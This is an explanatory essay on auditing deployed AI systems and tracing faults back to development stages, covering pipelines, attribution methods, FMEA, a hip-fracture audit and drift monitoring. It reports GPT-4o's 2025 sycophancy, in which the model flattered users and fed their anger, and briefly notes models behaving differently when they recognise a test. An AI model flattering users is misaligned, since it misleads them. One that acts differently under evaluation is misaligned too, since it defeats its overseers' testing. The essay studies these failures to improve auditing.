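# Auditing AI systems after deployment and tracing faults to their source in development

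## The development pipeline and what is audited after release

Auditing an AI system after deployment means checking whether a system that people already use gives good enough answers. Tracing a fault means working backwards from a bad answer to the step in development where the problem began. Tracing is hard for a modern chatbot because many teams, and sometimes several companies, shape its behaviour, and a bad answer rarely shows whose work produced it.

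In April 2025 the company OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its staff had to work out which of several changes had done it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) puts the likely blame on a combination, including a new training signal that rewarded answers for users' thumbs-up ratings. (Sycophancy is the field's word for telling people what they want to hear.)

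A flattering answer is *misleading* because it leaves the user believing something false, for instance that a reckless business plan is sound. An *inadequate* answer may contain nothing false but still not do the job, as when a coding assistant told to keep replies short leaves out an explanation the programmer needed. An auditor needs to know the truth to confirm that an answer misled someone. Confirming that an answer was inadequate requires a standard for what the system should be able to do, and often the best one available is its performance last month. Misleading answers are probably under-reported, since users who believe a false answer have no reason to complain about it.

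### The stages of the pipeline

The *development pipeline* is the ordered series of stages that produce a deployed system. "Upstream" means earlier in the pipeline than a given stage, and "downstream" means later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into six stages and adds that in practice they overlap and repeat. A finer division into eight stages is more useful for tracing faults. It also helps to consider a simpler kind of system, the predictive model, which takes a fixed set of facts about a case and returns a score. COMPAS, which estimates for US courts whether a defendant will reoffend, is a well-known example.

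Development starts with specification, when someone writes down what the system should do. OpenAI's specification is called the Model Spec. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had a whole section against sycophancy, so the model's flattery did not come from a mistaken written goal. For a predictive model, specification is mostly the choice of what to predict and which errors matter, and people can disagree about that for years. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer of COMPAS answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning a given score implied the same risk in every group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that audits without an agreed specification can reach opposite conclusions from the same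 data.

Next, developers collect text from across the internet, filter it and remove duplicates, and pay people to label examples. *Provenance*, the record of which data, code, settings and model versions produced a given output, has to start at this stage. A predictive model's data is usually a table of past cases with known outcomes, often small enough for one person to look through.

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, using billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. A simple predictive model has no pretraining. Developers fit it to the data in one go, often in minutes, and can simply refit it if they suspect a fault.

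*Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model further on examples of good responses. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, so one model's faults can pass to another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal tic that training had rewarded in earlier models and that reappeared in the fine-tuning examples for a later one. The nearest equivalent for a predictive model is refitting it on newer cases.

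Preference training and reinforcement learning come next. The model writes responses, one or more *reward signals* score them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals derive from *preference data*, which are pairs of responses that people or other models have marked as better and worse. Others score whether an answer is correct or safe. The weighting of the signals matters as much as the signals do, because adding a new signal dilutes the others. Predictive models mostly avoid this problem because they have a single measure of error.

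The developer then evaluates the model and decides whether to release it. In 2025 OpenAI's review combined automatic test sets, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small share of users. For a predictive model, the main test is its accuracy on past cases that the developer did not use to fit it.

Serving is the hardware and software that turn finished weights into replies. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, each with its own optimisations. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how unchanged models began giving worse answers on some servers in August 2025. By contrast, a predictive model's score comes from a short calculation, so two machines will nearly always produce the same one.

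The *system prompt* and tools such as web search come last. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the deployer places before every conversation. An engineer can change it in minutes without changing the weights, so it is easy to repair but also easy to break. In July 2025 a code update restored discarded instructions to Grok, the chatbot on X, and they stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. A predictive model has a cut-off score instead of a prompt, and someone acts when a score is above it.

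Developers usually judge a training run's health by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples, but loss is a poor guide to whether the run is correct. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's system for checking training runs. The researchers applied it to five released models on three software frameworks and found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued and the loss fell but the result was wrong. In one case, the loading code transposed a set of matrices in all 32 of a model's "expert" sub-networks. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Checks that compared one part of training with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. The study covered only further training of existing models, but the same kinds of code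 run during pretraining.

The table gives one typical fault for each stage and the record that would show it.

| Stage | Typical fault | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written goal does not settle which of two measures of fairness counts | Dated versions of the specification, with the reasons for each choice |
| Data collection and labelling | The data hardly covers one group of users | Source and date of each dataset, counts by group, instructions to labellers |
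| Pretraining | After a crash, the run resumes from a different state than the one it saved | The saved state, compared value by value with the state after loading |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training skips the token that ends a reply, so the model does not learn to stop; Wen and colleagues found this in one model | The exact tokens that counted towards the loss, compared with the model's official format |
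| Preference training and reinforcement learning | A reward signal favours a quirk of style | Each signal's scores, stored separately, for outputs with and without the quirk |
| Evaluation and release decision | No test covers the behaviour, and good averages outweigh testers' unease | List of tests and results, testers' written comments, the name of whoever decided |
| Serving | Requests go to servers with the wrong configuration | Request logs with server and software version; the same prompts run on a reference set-up |
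| System prompt and tools | An update brings back old instructions | Version history of the full prompt; test results with each line removed in turn |

Most of these records are of little use if a developer starts keeping them only after complaints arrive. Using some of them can also conflict with users' privacy. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations to protect privacy, and acknowledges that this slowed its search for the serving faults because engineers could not read the exchanges that had gone wrong.

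### Monitoring, audit and investigation

*Monitoring* is the continuous measurement of a live system's inputs, outputs and effects. It is used partly to detect *drift*, a change over time in what users send or in which answers are correct. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Fault tracing draws mostly on functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and operations (whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure). The paper defines monitoring as any measurement made once a system is in at least partial use. That would include audits, so the narrower definition above is more useful here.

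An *audit* is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria that ends in a documented finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, distinguishes two activities that an audit may combine. Evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification checks whether a claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used. The proposal also argues for repeated assessment, because a finding about a product that changes every few weeks is soon out of date.

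An *incident investigation* establishes what caused a particular failure and which checks failed to catch it. For the flattering chatbot, monitoring would mean counting sycophantic replies in live traffic each day, an audit would test ChatGPT against the Model Spec's section on sycophancy, and the investigation was OpenAI's search for the change that caused the flattery. An organisation can do one of these well and the others badly. For example, it might watch the count rise for weeks without looking for the cause, or explain one failure without counting similar ones.

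### Where a fault enters and which check missed it

A fault's *originating stage* is the stage at which it entered the system. Its *missed check* is the test or review that should have caught it before release. Manufacturers have long distinguished the two. In the "eight disciplines" method, common in the car industry, engineers must establish both why a problem occurred and why it went unnoticed (ASQ, *Eight Disciplines 8D*). AllAboutLean's *The Eight Disciplines Problem Solving (8D)* uses the term "escape point" for the place where someone should have detected the problem.

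The flattery most likely originated in reinforcement learning, and it went undetected in evaluation, where OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Correcting the reward signals removes this case of flattery, while adding a test gives the company a chance of catching the next one, whatever its cause.

A fault can originate at more than one stage. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a serving fault that sometimes dropped the most likely next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed a separate compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. An auditor could trace the fault to the compiler or to the removal. A useful finding would record both, because the people who can fix the compiler did not make the decision to remove the workaround.

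Whether anyone was careless is a separate question. *Due diligence* at a stage means the checks that a competent developer would have made with what was then known. The standard is limited to what was known then because most faults look obvious afterwards. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the assistant kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier actions. The change passed human and automated code review. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that when Anthropic reran the automated review during its investigation, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug, given enough of the surrounding code, and Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the change shipped, so it would be unfair to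 fault the original review for not using it. It seems fairer to expect a test that resumed an idle session and continued for several turns, since the change was designed for idle sessions.

OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy in GPT-4o is harder to excuse, because its staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had warned against sycophancy in its own specification.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

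Some faults arise only after the tests have run. Routine infrastructure changes introduced the serving faults at Anthropic when the affected models were already in use, so better testing of the weights could not have found them.

Live inputs also differ from test inputs, and the way people use a system changes over time. OpenAI observed that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in a reply to a recipe request, so a test set that fairly represented users in 2024 would have understated the harm in 2025.

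Then there is the arithmetic of rare events. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. If query $i$ has probability $p_i$ of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one among $n$ queries is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of showing the fault, but a million live queries will almost certainly produce it. Even if 1,000 independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence.

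Jones and colleagues partly solve this problem. They estimate the probability that each query would produce the bad output, which can be tiny without being zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for changes in how the system is used.

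A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Developers check its output for remarks that it seems to be in an evaluation, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the absence of such remarks does not show that the model is unaware. One response is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes a representative sample of real conversations with users, has the candidate model write new replies, and estimates how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. It then repeats the measurement on live traffic after release to check the estimates. Using real conversations removes most of the cues that give a test away, and the check after release can show that the forecast was wrong, which is not possible with ordinary test scores. Because the conversations were held with earlier models, the test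 cannot include new kinds of requests that people start making after the new model is released.

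## Audit frameworks that link a failure to a development stage

When a fault gets past the tests before release, the obvious guess about which development stage caused it can be wrong. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, give an invented example. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks from hospital records and finds that it misses more of them in women. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks. She adds more and retrains, and the model gets better at diagnosing women. Her colleague builds a model that predicts from a CV whether an applicant would make a good lab technician, and it seldom picks women. He also adds more women and retrains, but nothing changes. His model had learned from human ratings of earlier applicants, and the raters had marked women down, so the ratings he added carried the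 same bias.

### The counterfactual test

Both used a simple *counterfactual test*, in which a stage is a source of a failure if correcting it and re-running every later stage would remove the failure. The re-run is necessary because editing the training data doesn't change a model that has already been trained. The medical researcher's result suggests that the fault was in data collection. Her colleague's result suggests that a shortage of women was not the problem, but the labels may still be at fault. He could check them by having people rate the applicants again without knowing their sex, then retraining the model.

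Correcting the source stage means fixing something that was wrong by that stage's own standard, such as mislabelled examples or a reward for the wrong behaviour. Adding a filter that blocks bad answers before they reach the user would remove almost any failure, but the lack of a filter is not the source of every failure. An auditor therefore has to know what each stage should have done, which is one reason audit frameworks require so much documentation.

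Sometimes the test wrongly rules out a stage that caused the failure. Suppose the hiring data had both biased ratings and far too few women, and either problem was enough to make the model reject women. Correcting either one alone would leave the failure in place, so the auditor would have to correct both at once to find the cause.

Retraining also changes more than the auditor intends. A model mixes together everything it learned from, so a correction meant for one kind of answer can alter others. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, quote an engineers' slogan for this, "Change Anything Change Everything". If a failure disappears after a re-run, the correction may have removed it, or the model may have come out slightly different by chance. To tell which, the auditor can re-run the same stages without the correction, preferably more than once, and check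 whether the failure returns.

### Two changes that do harm together

The counterfactual test gets harder to interpret when changes interact. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 to such a combination of changes. Suppose a chatbot gives misleading answers to 2% of queries, and the rate is 3% with either change A or change B alone but 12% with both. Removing either change from the version with both cuts the rate from 12% to 3%, so by the test both are sources and each accounts for nine percentage points. These contributions add up to 18 points, although the rate rose by only ten.

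Game theory has a standard way of dividing up such a total, the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley. One introduces the changes in every possible order, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. A adds one point if it comes first and nine if it comes second:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(3-2)+(12-3)\big]=5.$$

B's share is also five points, so the shares now add up to ten. Eight of those points arise only when both changes are present ($12-3-3+2=8$). The Shapley value gives each change four of these eight points, plus the one point that the change causes alone.

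The Shapley shares don't show how far the failure rate would fall if an engineer removed only one of the changes. Suppose that on a second chatbot A alone gives 7%, B alone gives 7% and both give 12%. The shares are again five points each, but removing either change lowers the rate only to 7%, compared with 3% on the first chatbot. An auditor should therefore report all four rates as well as the shares.

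The shares are even less useful for assigning blame. Suppose team A shipped first, after testing 1,000 queries on the old version and 1,000 on the new. It would have seen about 20 bad answers on the old version and 30 on the new, a difference that occurs fairly often by chance. Team B then ran the same test for its own change, added on top of A's, and would have seen bad answers rise from about 30 to 120. The two teams' shares are equal, but only team B had a result that should have stopped a release. If instead both teams had tested against the old version and shipped on the same day, neither would have had any warning. The missed check would then be a test of the combined release, and the fault would lie with whoever was responsible for ordering that test.

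Calculating exact shares also requires many versions of the system. Two changes require four versions, and ten require 1,024. That may be feasible for edits to a system prompt, but it is not for changes to pretraining, where each version can take weeks. Auditors therefore need a way to decide which stages to suspect first.

### Seven places where harm can enter

Suresh and Guttag list seven possible sources of harm in machine learning, arranged by stage. They call each one a "bias" in a broad sense of the word.

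| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unfair | Models of word meaning associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too few of some group | About 45% of the photos in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters | Scores such as COMPAS treat arrests as a measure of crime, although police patrol minority areas more heavily |
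| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool takes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in young Chicagoans' posts |
| Learning bias | The training objective improves one thing at the expense of another | Training that protects privacy lowers accuracy for under-represented groups |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people who will use the system | Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
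| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use predictions of reoffending to help set the length of sentences |

They also write the pipeline as a chain of functions, which helps to show why some repairs fail. A function $s$ draws a sample from the population. Two more functions turn what a developer cares about into what can be recorded, $r$ for the inputs and $t$ for the labels, as when a supervisor's rating stands for an applicant's ability. The model $f$ learns to predict the recorded labels from the recorded inputs. The function $k$ computes the model's test score, and $h$ turns its output into a decision, often with a person involved. Collecting more data changes $s$, which can cure representation bias, but the new examples still pass through the same $t$, so a biased label survives. This is why more data did not fix the hiring model. Choosing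 better labels, in turn, does little for a group that is hardly in the sample.

An auditor can use Suresh and Guttag's list of biases to choose which correction to try first, though the categories overlap. For example, making a model more compact tends to reduce accuracy most on rare kinds of example, so learning bias worsens the effects of under-representation. Evaluation bias also fits awkwardly in the list. A benchmark with few dark-skinned women kept the average score of face-analysis products high, which hid how badly they recognised these women but didn't cause the problem, so it was mainly a missed check. Suresh and Guttag include evaluation bias because developers build towards the benchmarks they expect to face.

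The list predates today's chatbots and has some gaps. A badly chosen reward signal would have to count as learning bias. Serving bugs like the ones that made Claude's answers worse in August 2025 have no obvious place, because the list covers choices about data, models and their use, on the assumption that the software does what its developers intended.

### Five steps and the documents they leave

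To correct the right stage of development, an investigator needs a record of what happened at each one. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed an internal audit to produce this record, borrowing parts of it from aerospace, medical devices and finance. A company's own employees carry out the audit before launch, because outsiders can usually see a model's outputs but not its training data or intermediate versions.

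The audit has five steps: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. One of the paper's two invented cases is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It detects smiles with a model trained on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs. The audit's documents would help later if, for example, the booth went into service and often failed to detect older customers' smiles.

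*Scoping* establishes what the product is for and whom it might harm. The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of the company's principles, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. If the requirements called for a booth that works for adults of any age, the fault entered at a later stage. If they didn't cover age, the fault may have originated in the requirements.

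*Mapping* records how the system fits together and who built each part. It produces a map of the people involved, a diagram of the system, transcripts of interviews with the engineers, and the start of a list of possible failures. The investigator now knows whom to ask about the choice of CelebA. The interviews matter because they can explain why engineers made their decisions, which test scores don't record, and because decisions that are each sensible in their own context can still cause trouble in combination.

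In *artifact collection*, auditors gather the technical documents and use a checklist to see what is missing. The two main documents are the model card, which describes a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what is in it. According to CelebA's datasheet, 77.8% of the faces are aged 45 or under, so representation bias is a good first guess at the cause of a failure.

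During *Testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail. They keep the results and a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. If nobody tested the booth on older faces, the investigator has found the missed check. If somebody did test it on them and it performed poorly, the investigator next asks who saw the result.

In the last step, *reflection*, auditors and engineers compare the results with the commitments made during scoping and agree on a plan to fix the problems. A summary report and a "design history file" collect the audit's documentation so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions. For example, if the plan called for more photographs of older people and the team launched without adding them, the release decision was at fault as well as the data.

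These documents help a lot in tracing a single failure, provided that people wrote them at the time. Raji and colleagues let auditors request or write missing ones afterwards, which makes sense in a review before launch but helps little in tracing a fault. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests.

Another difficulty is that the audit is, in the paper's words, "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", while a company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt in an afternoon. A design history file that closed at launch would not include that change. For a product that keeps changing, engineers would have to add an entry with each release, and probably automate most of that work.

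### Scoring failures before they happen

The list of possible failures begun in the mapping step is a *failure modes and effects analysis*, or FMEA. Engineers write down how each step of a process could fail, why, and what would follow, then score each failure. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, apply FMEA to a simplified clinic in which an AI system marks tumours on a scan and a doctor decides on treatment.

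They give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. For likelihood, 1 means that it happens less than 0.01% of the time and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe. The third score is for difficulty of detection, where 10 means that the clinic would catch the failure at most 20% of the time. The product of the three is the *risk priority number*. These are four of their rows:

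| Possible failure | Likelihood | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault makes the AI output wrong | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The input is outside the range the model can handle | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| A doctor misinterprets the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| The model is unreliable and gives a wrong output | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The unreliable model ranks highest mainly because nobody would notice its mistakes. If the clinic had a second doctor check each scan, and this lowered the detection score from 10 to 3, the product of the scores would fall from 240 to 72 with no change to the model.

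An FMEA helps with tracing because it lists in advance the development stages where a failure could originate and includes a detection score that predicts how likely the checks are to miss it. After a real failure, an investigator can compare these predictions with what happened. If the failure has no row in the table, nobody foresaw it. If it had a detection score of 1, meaning the team was almost certain to catch it, and still went unnoticed for a month, the team trusted one of its checks too much.

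The numbers themselves are experts' guesses and deserve less trust. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) calls the risk priority number arbitrary, uses it only to rank risks, and warns against treating it as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. Even the ranking can mislead, because the scores only show order and multiplying them has no clear meaning. A rare catastrophe that is moderately hard to detect ($1\times10\times4$) gets the same 40 as a constant nuisance that is easy to spot ($10\times2\times2$), though most people would want to deal with the catastrophe first.

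Mercolli and colleagues pair the FMEA with a *fault tree*, which starts from the harm and works backwards. An "and" gate joins causes that must all occur, such as the AI system missing a tumour and the doctor failing to notice. An "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own, such as a bad scan or a bad model producing a wrong output. An auditor can use the gates to predict the result of the counterfactual test. Correcting either cause behind an "and" gate prevents the harm, but if both causes behind an "or" gate are present, the auditor has to correct them together to prevent it.

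### An audit of a hip-fracture detector

Liu and colleagues adapted the five steps for hospitals. Scoping now includes defining the system's intended use and its intended effect on patients, and mapping covers a patient's path through the hospital as well as the software. More importantly, they assign separate tasks to developers, who can alter the model, and to hospitals, which can only alter how and when staff rely on it.

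*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates an audit method on a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The team trained the model on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and audited it before any clinical use, though the method is also meant for systems already in service. On 400 new X-rays, half of them with fractures, the model had an AUC of 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists. AUC is the probability that a random fracture scores higher than a random healthy hip. The model made ten errors.

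The auditors scored each foreseeable failure from 1 to 4 for severity and likelihood. They dropped the detection score because hospital staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures, so nearly every failure would have had the same score. Then they compared the model's accuracy across patient groups and fracture types and found nothing alarming.

The simplest and most useful step was having a radiologist look at every error. The radiologist noticed that several involved abnormal bones, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease. Nobody had labelled such cases, so the team searched the images and found six. The model had got half of them wrong, compared with 2.5% of the whole set. It had also missed one badly displaced fracture that a person would have spotted easily, but there was little to learn from a single error.

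The 50% error rate for abnormal bones comes from three errors in six X-rays, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also picked out this group after seeing the errors, which makes a high error rate more likely to arise by chance. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the purpose was to discover possible weaknesses, not to prove them. I think three errors are enough reason to collect more X-rays of abnormal bones, but not to put an error rate in a safety report.

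The team then tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford in California. The AUC was still 0.980, but the model now missed a quarter of the fractures, compared with 4.5% in Adelaide. Here the auditors did run something close to a counterfactual test, changing only the cut-off score above which the model reports a fracture, from 0.62 to 0.0001. The model then caught 97.4% of the fractures but wrongly flagged about 12% of healthy hips. So it could still tell fractures from healthy hips fairly well, and most of the fault lay in using Adelaide's cut-off at Stanford. The 97.4% is probably optimistic, because the team chose the new cut-off using the same 81 images. The result also doesn't explain why the scores were lower at Stanford.

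No one ran an equivalent test for the abnormal bones. A shortage of such cases in the training data is a plausible cause, but confirming it would have required adding more of them and retraining the model. Liu and colleagues say a developer can respond to a failure by retraining, moving the cut-off or narrowing the intended use. A hospital can add human checks, restrict the system to certain patients or withdraw it. For the hip model, they suggest further monitoring and, if the problem proves real, excluding patients with deformed hips. These steps would protect patients but would not show where the fault came from.

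Comparing groups can also sometimes hint at the cause of a failure. Liu and colleagues describe a model for spotting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays that had an overall AUC of 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one. The model had partly learned to recognise the treatment, which suggests the fault came from the training images.

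They consider access to the full training data a low priority because, in their view, errors in training are weak evidence about errors in use. They also think that submitting new cases and seeing the outputs provides most of the benefit of full access. This seems right for finding failures, but it is much less true for tracing them, because a hospital that can only submit X-rays can't correct an earlier stage and re-run the later ones.

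### What audits of whole systems cover

The hip-fracture audit covered one model from one team. But many AI products combine parts from several companies, and a fault can arise where the parts meet. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed the literature on what they call system integration audits, which examine these connections.

Reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 for work on auditing AI and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Software removed 1,443 duplicates and 25 retracted papers. The reviewers then screened the rest for documents in English that proposed, conducted, supported or reviewed an audit of an AI system and that looked beyond the model itself. Two reviewers had to agree on each document, and three discussed the disputed ones. The reviewers kept 58 documents.

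Of these, 87.9% dealt with data or other inputs, 67.2% with the model, 65.5% with its outputs and 48.3% with how users interact with it. About half (51.7%) considered the setting where people use the system, and 77.6% considered its wider social context. These categories are too broad to show whether auditors can trace a fault in a chatbot. They don't separate pretraining from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an audit could count as covering "the model" without examining a reward signal.

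Only 29.3% of the documents concerned general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. About a tenth checked whether the connected parts were compatible, and 6.9% checked whether it was clear who had authority over decisions. Some audits claimed to assess a system but measured only the model's accuracy. Only about a quarter involved outside suppliers, and Davis and colleagues found that the company supplying a general-purpose model and the company building on it rarely worked together to trace a problem from end to end. This is a serious gap for fault tracing because a company that builds on someone else's model usually can't inspect or re-run the stages that produced it. The reviewers selected documents for looking beyond the model, so AI audits in general probably do worse.

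The review is already somewhat dated, as its search ended two years ago. Newer work may well pay more attention to chatbots and agents.

### Whether the frameworks find faults

There is good evidence for the criticism that these frameworks record what a company meant to do, and that hardly anyone has checked whether they find faults. Davis and colleagues found that 65.5% of the documents they reviewed described or proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. Both cases in Raji and colleagues are imaginary, and the scores in the clinic's FMEA are illustrative. A company could fill in every document a framework requires and still ship a product with a serious fault that nobody had thought to list.

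The hip-fracture audit is the best reply. The model had outperformed radiologists, and its AUC had held up at a second hospital, so a developer who looked only at those figures could have deployed it. The audit and the accompanying tests found a cut-off that would have missed a quarter of fractures at Stanford and a possible weakness with abnormal bones. Records of intentions also have some value, because an investigator can't tell whether a stage went wrong without knowing what it was supposed to do.

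This example shows that a careful audit can find faults that don't show up in headline figures, but it is weaker evidence for the framework. Oakden-Rayner helped build the model, carried out the audit and co-wrote the method, so the example doesn't show how well a hospital's own staff would do with the same instructions. The most important discovery came from an expert reviewing the errors one at a time, which a good radiologist might have done without any framework. Nobody knows how many faults the audit missed.

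Researchers could get better evidence by planting known faults at known stages of a pipeline and asking two groups of auditors to find them, one with the framework's documents and one without. Each group's score would be the number of faults it traced to the right stage, minus a penalty for blaming a stage that had no fault. Neither Raji and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a trial.

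## Statistical monitoring of live outputs

Somebody has to decide to start an audit like the hip-fracture one. Statistical monitoring can help the developer of a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day make that decision before anyone knows what the fault is or where it began. It compares measurements from the live system with the same measurements from a period when the system worked acceptably.

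### Drift in inputs and in outcomes

The cheapest numbers to compare describe what users send, because nobody has to judge any answers. Suppose a developer sorts conversations by topic. Let $p_i$ be topic $i$'s share in the reference period and $q_i$ its share this week. A common distance between the two sets of shares is the *population stability index*:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

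The index is zero when the shares match and rises as they diverge. If personal advice grows from 25% to 35% of conversations, while coding falls from 40% to 35% and writing from 35% to 30%, the index is 0.048. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) follows the common convention that a value below 0.1 is not a significant difference. A developer using this rule would ignore the change, even though the share of conversations in which flattery does the most harm had grown by two-fifths.

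A significance test would give the opposite impression. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, chance alone would produce a shift this large less than once in a billion tries. The test shows that the change is real and the index that it is modest, but neither shows whether it matters. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) combines a significance test with a measure of the shift's size, for data with a moderate number of categories. For a continuous quantity such as reply length, a developer might use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

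These tests can fail badly on real traffic. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) tried several of them on data from the online retailer Trendyol, with drift planted in it. Two versions of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm at every check, with or without drift. One did so because the reference and live samples came from different sampling procedures, which created a gap of about 0.20 on some columns, compared with about 0.06 from the planted drift. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners keep asking for guidance on monitoring methods.

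Answers can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. When a government changes a tax threshold, people ask the same question as before, but the old answer is now wrong. A serving fault looks similar from outside because replies to ordinary prompts get worse. To catch either problem, the developer has to know whether answers are right, and may find out late or never. For example, a lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a chatbot's developer seldom learns whether a user's business plan failed.

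Developers rely on indirect signs of answer quality, such as how often users rephrase a question or how another model grades the answer. They also need to separate harmful changes from benign ones, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) emphasises. For example, students returning in September change the inputs without making any answer worse, and a team that investigated every such change would soon stop responding to alarms.

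### Checking every day

A test at the usual 5% significance level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If a team runs it on fresh data every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%.

Sequential tests, which date back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, avoid this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. One modern kind works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets each day that the system has got worse, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If the system hasn't changed, the chance that the balance ever reaches twenty units is at most one in twenty, so engineers can check it as often as they like and raise the alarm the first time it reaches twenty. *WATCH* (2025) develops tests of this kind for deployed AI systems.

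### Auditing as the monitoring of constraints

In June 2026 Vadlamani and colleagues proposed treating auditing in general as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". The auditor first states a measurable constraint, such as the US four-fifths rule, under which an employer should select members of every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Live observations are noisy and incomplete, so the auditor estimates the risk that the system is violating the constraint, keeps updating that estimate, and intervenes when it passes an agreed threshold. Developers use the findings in the next version, and the audit has succeeded if that version passes. Vadlamani and colleagues acknowledge that safety is harder to write down as a constraint than fairness.

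This position paper has no formal model or theorem, so any guarantee has to come from the methods it recommends. One of these, conformal fairness, audits a classifier on held-out data. It requires those data to be *exchangeable* with the calibration data, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their joint probability. Drift usually breaks this condition, which limits the method's use on live systems. The paper also points to sequential tests, which are better suited to live monitoring.

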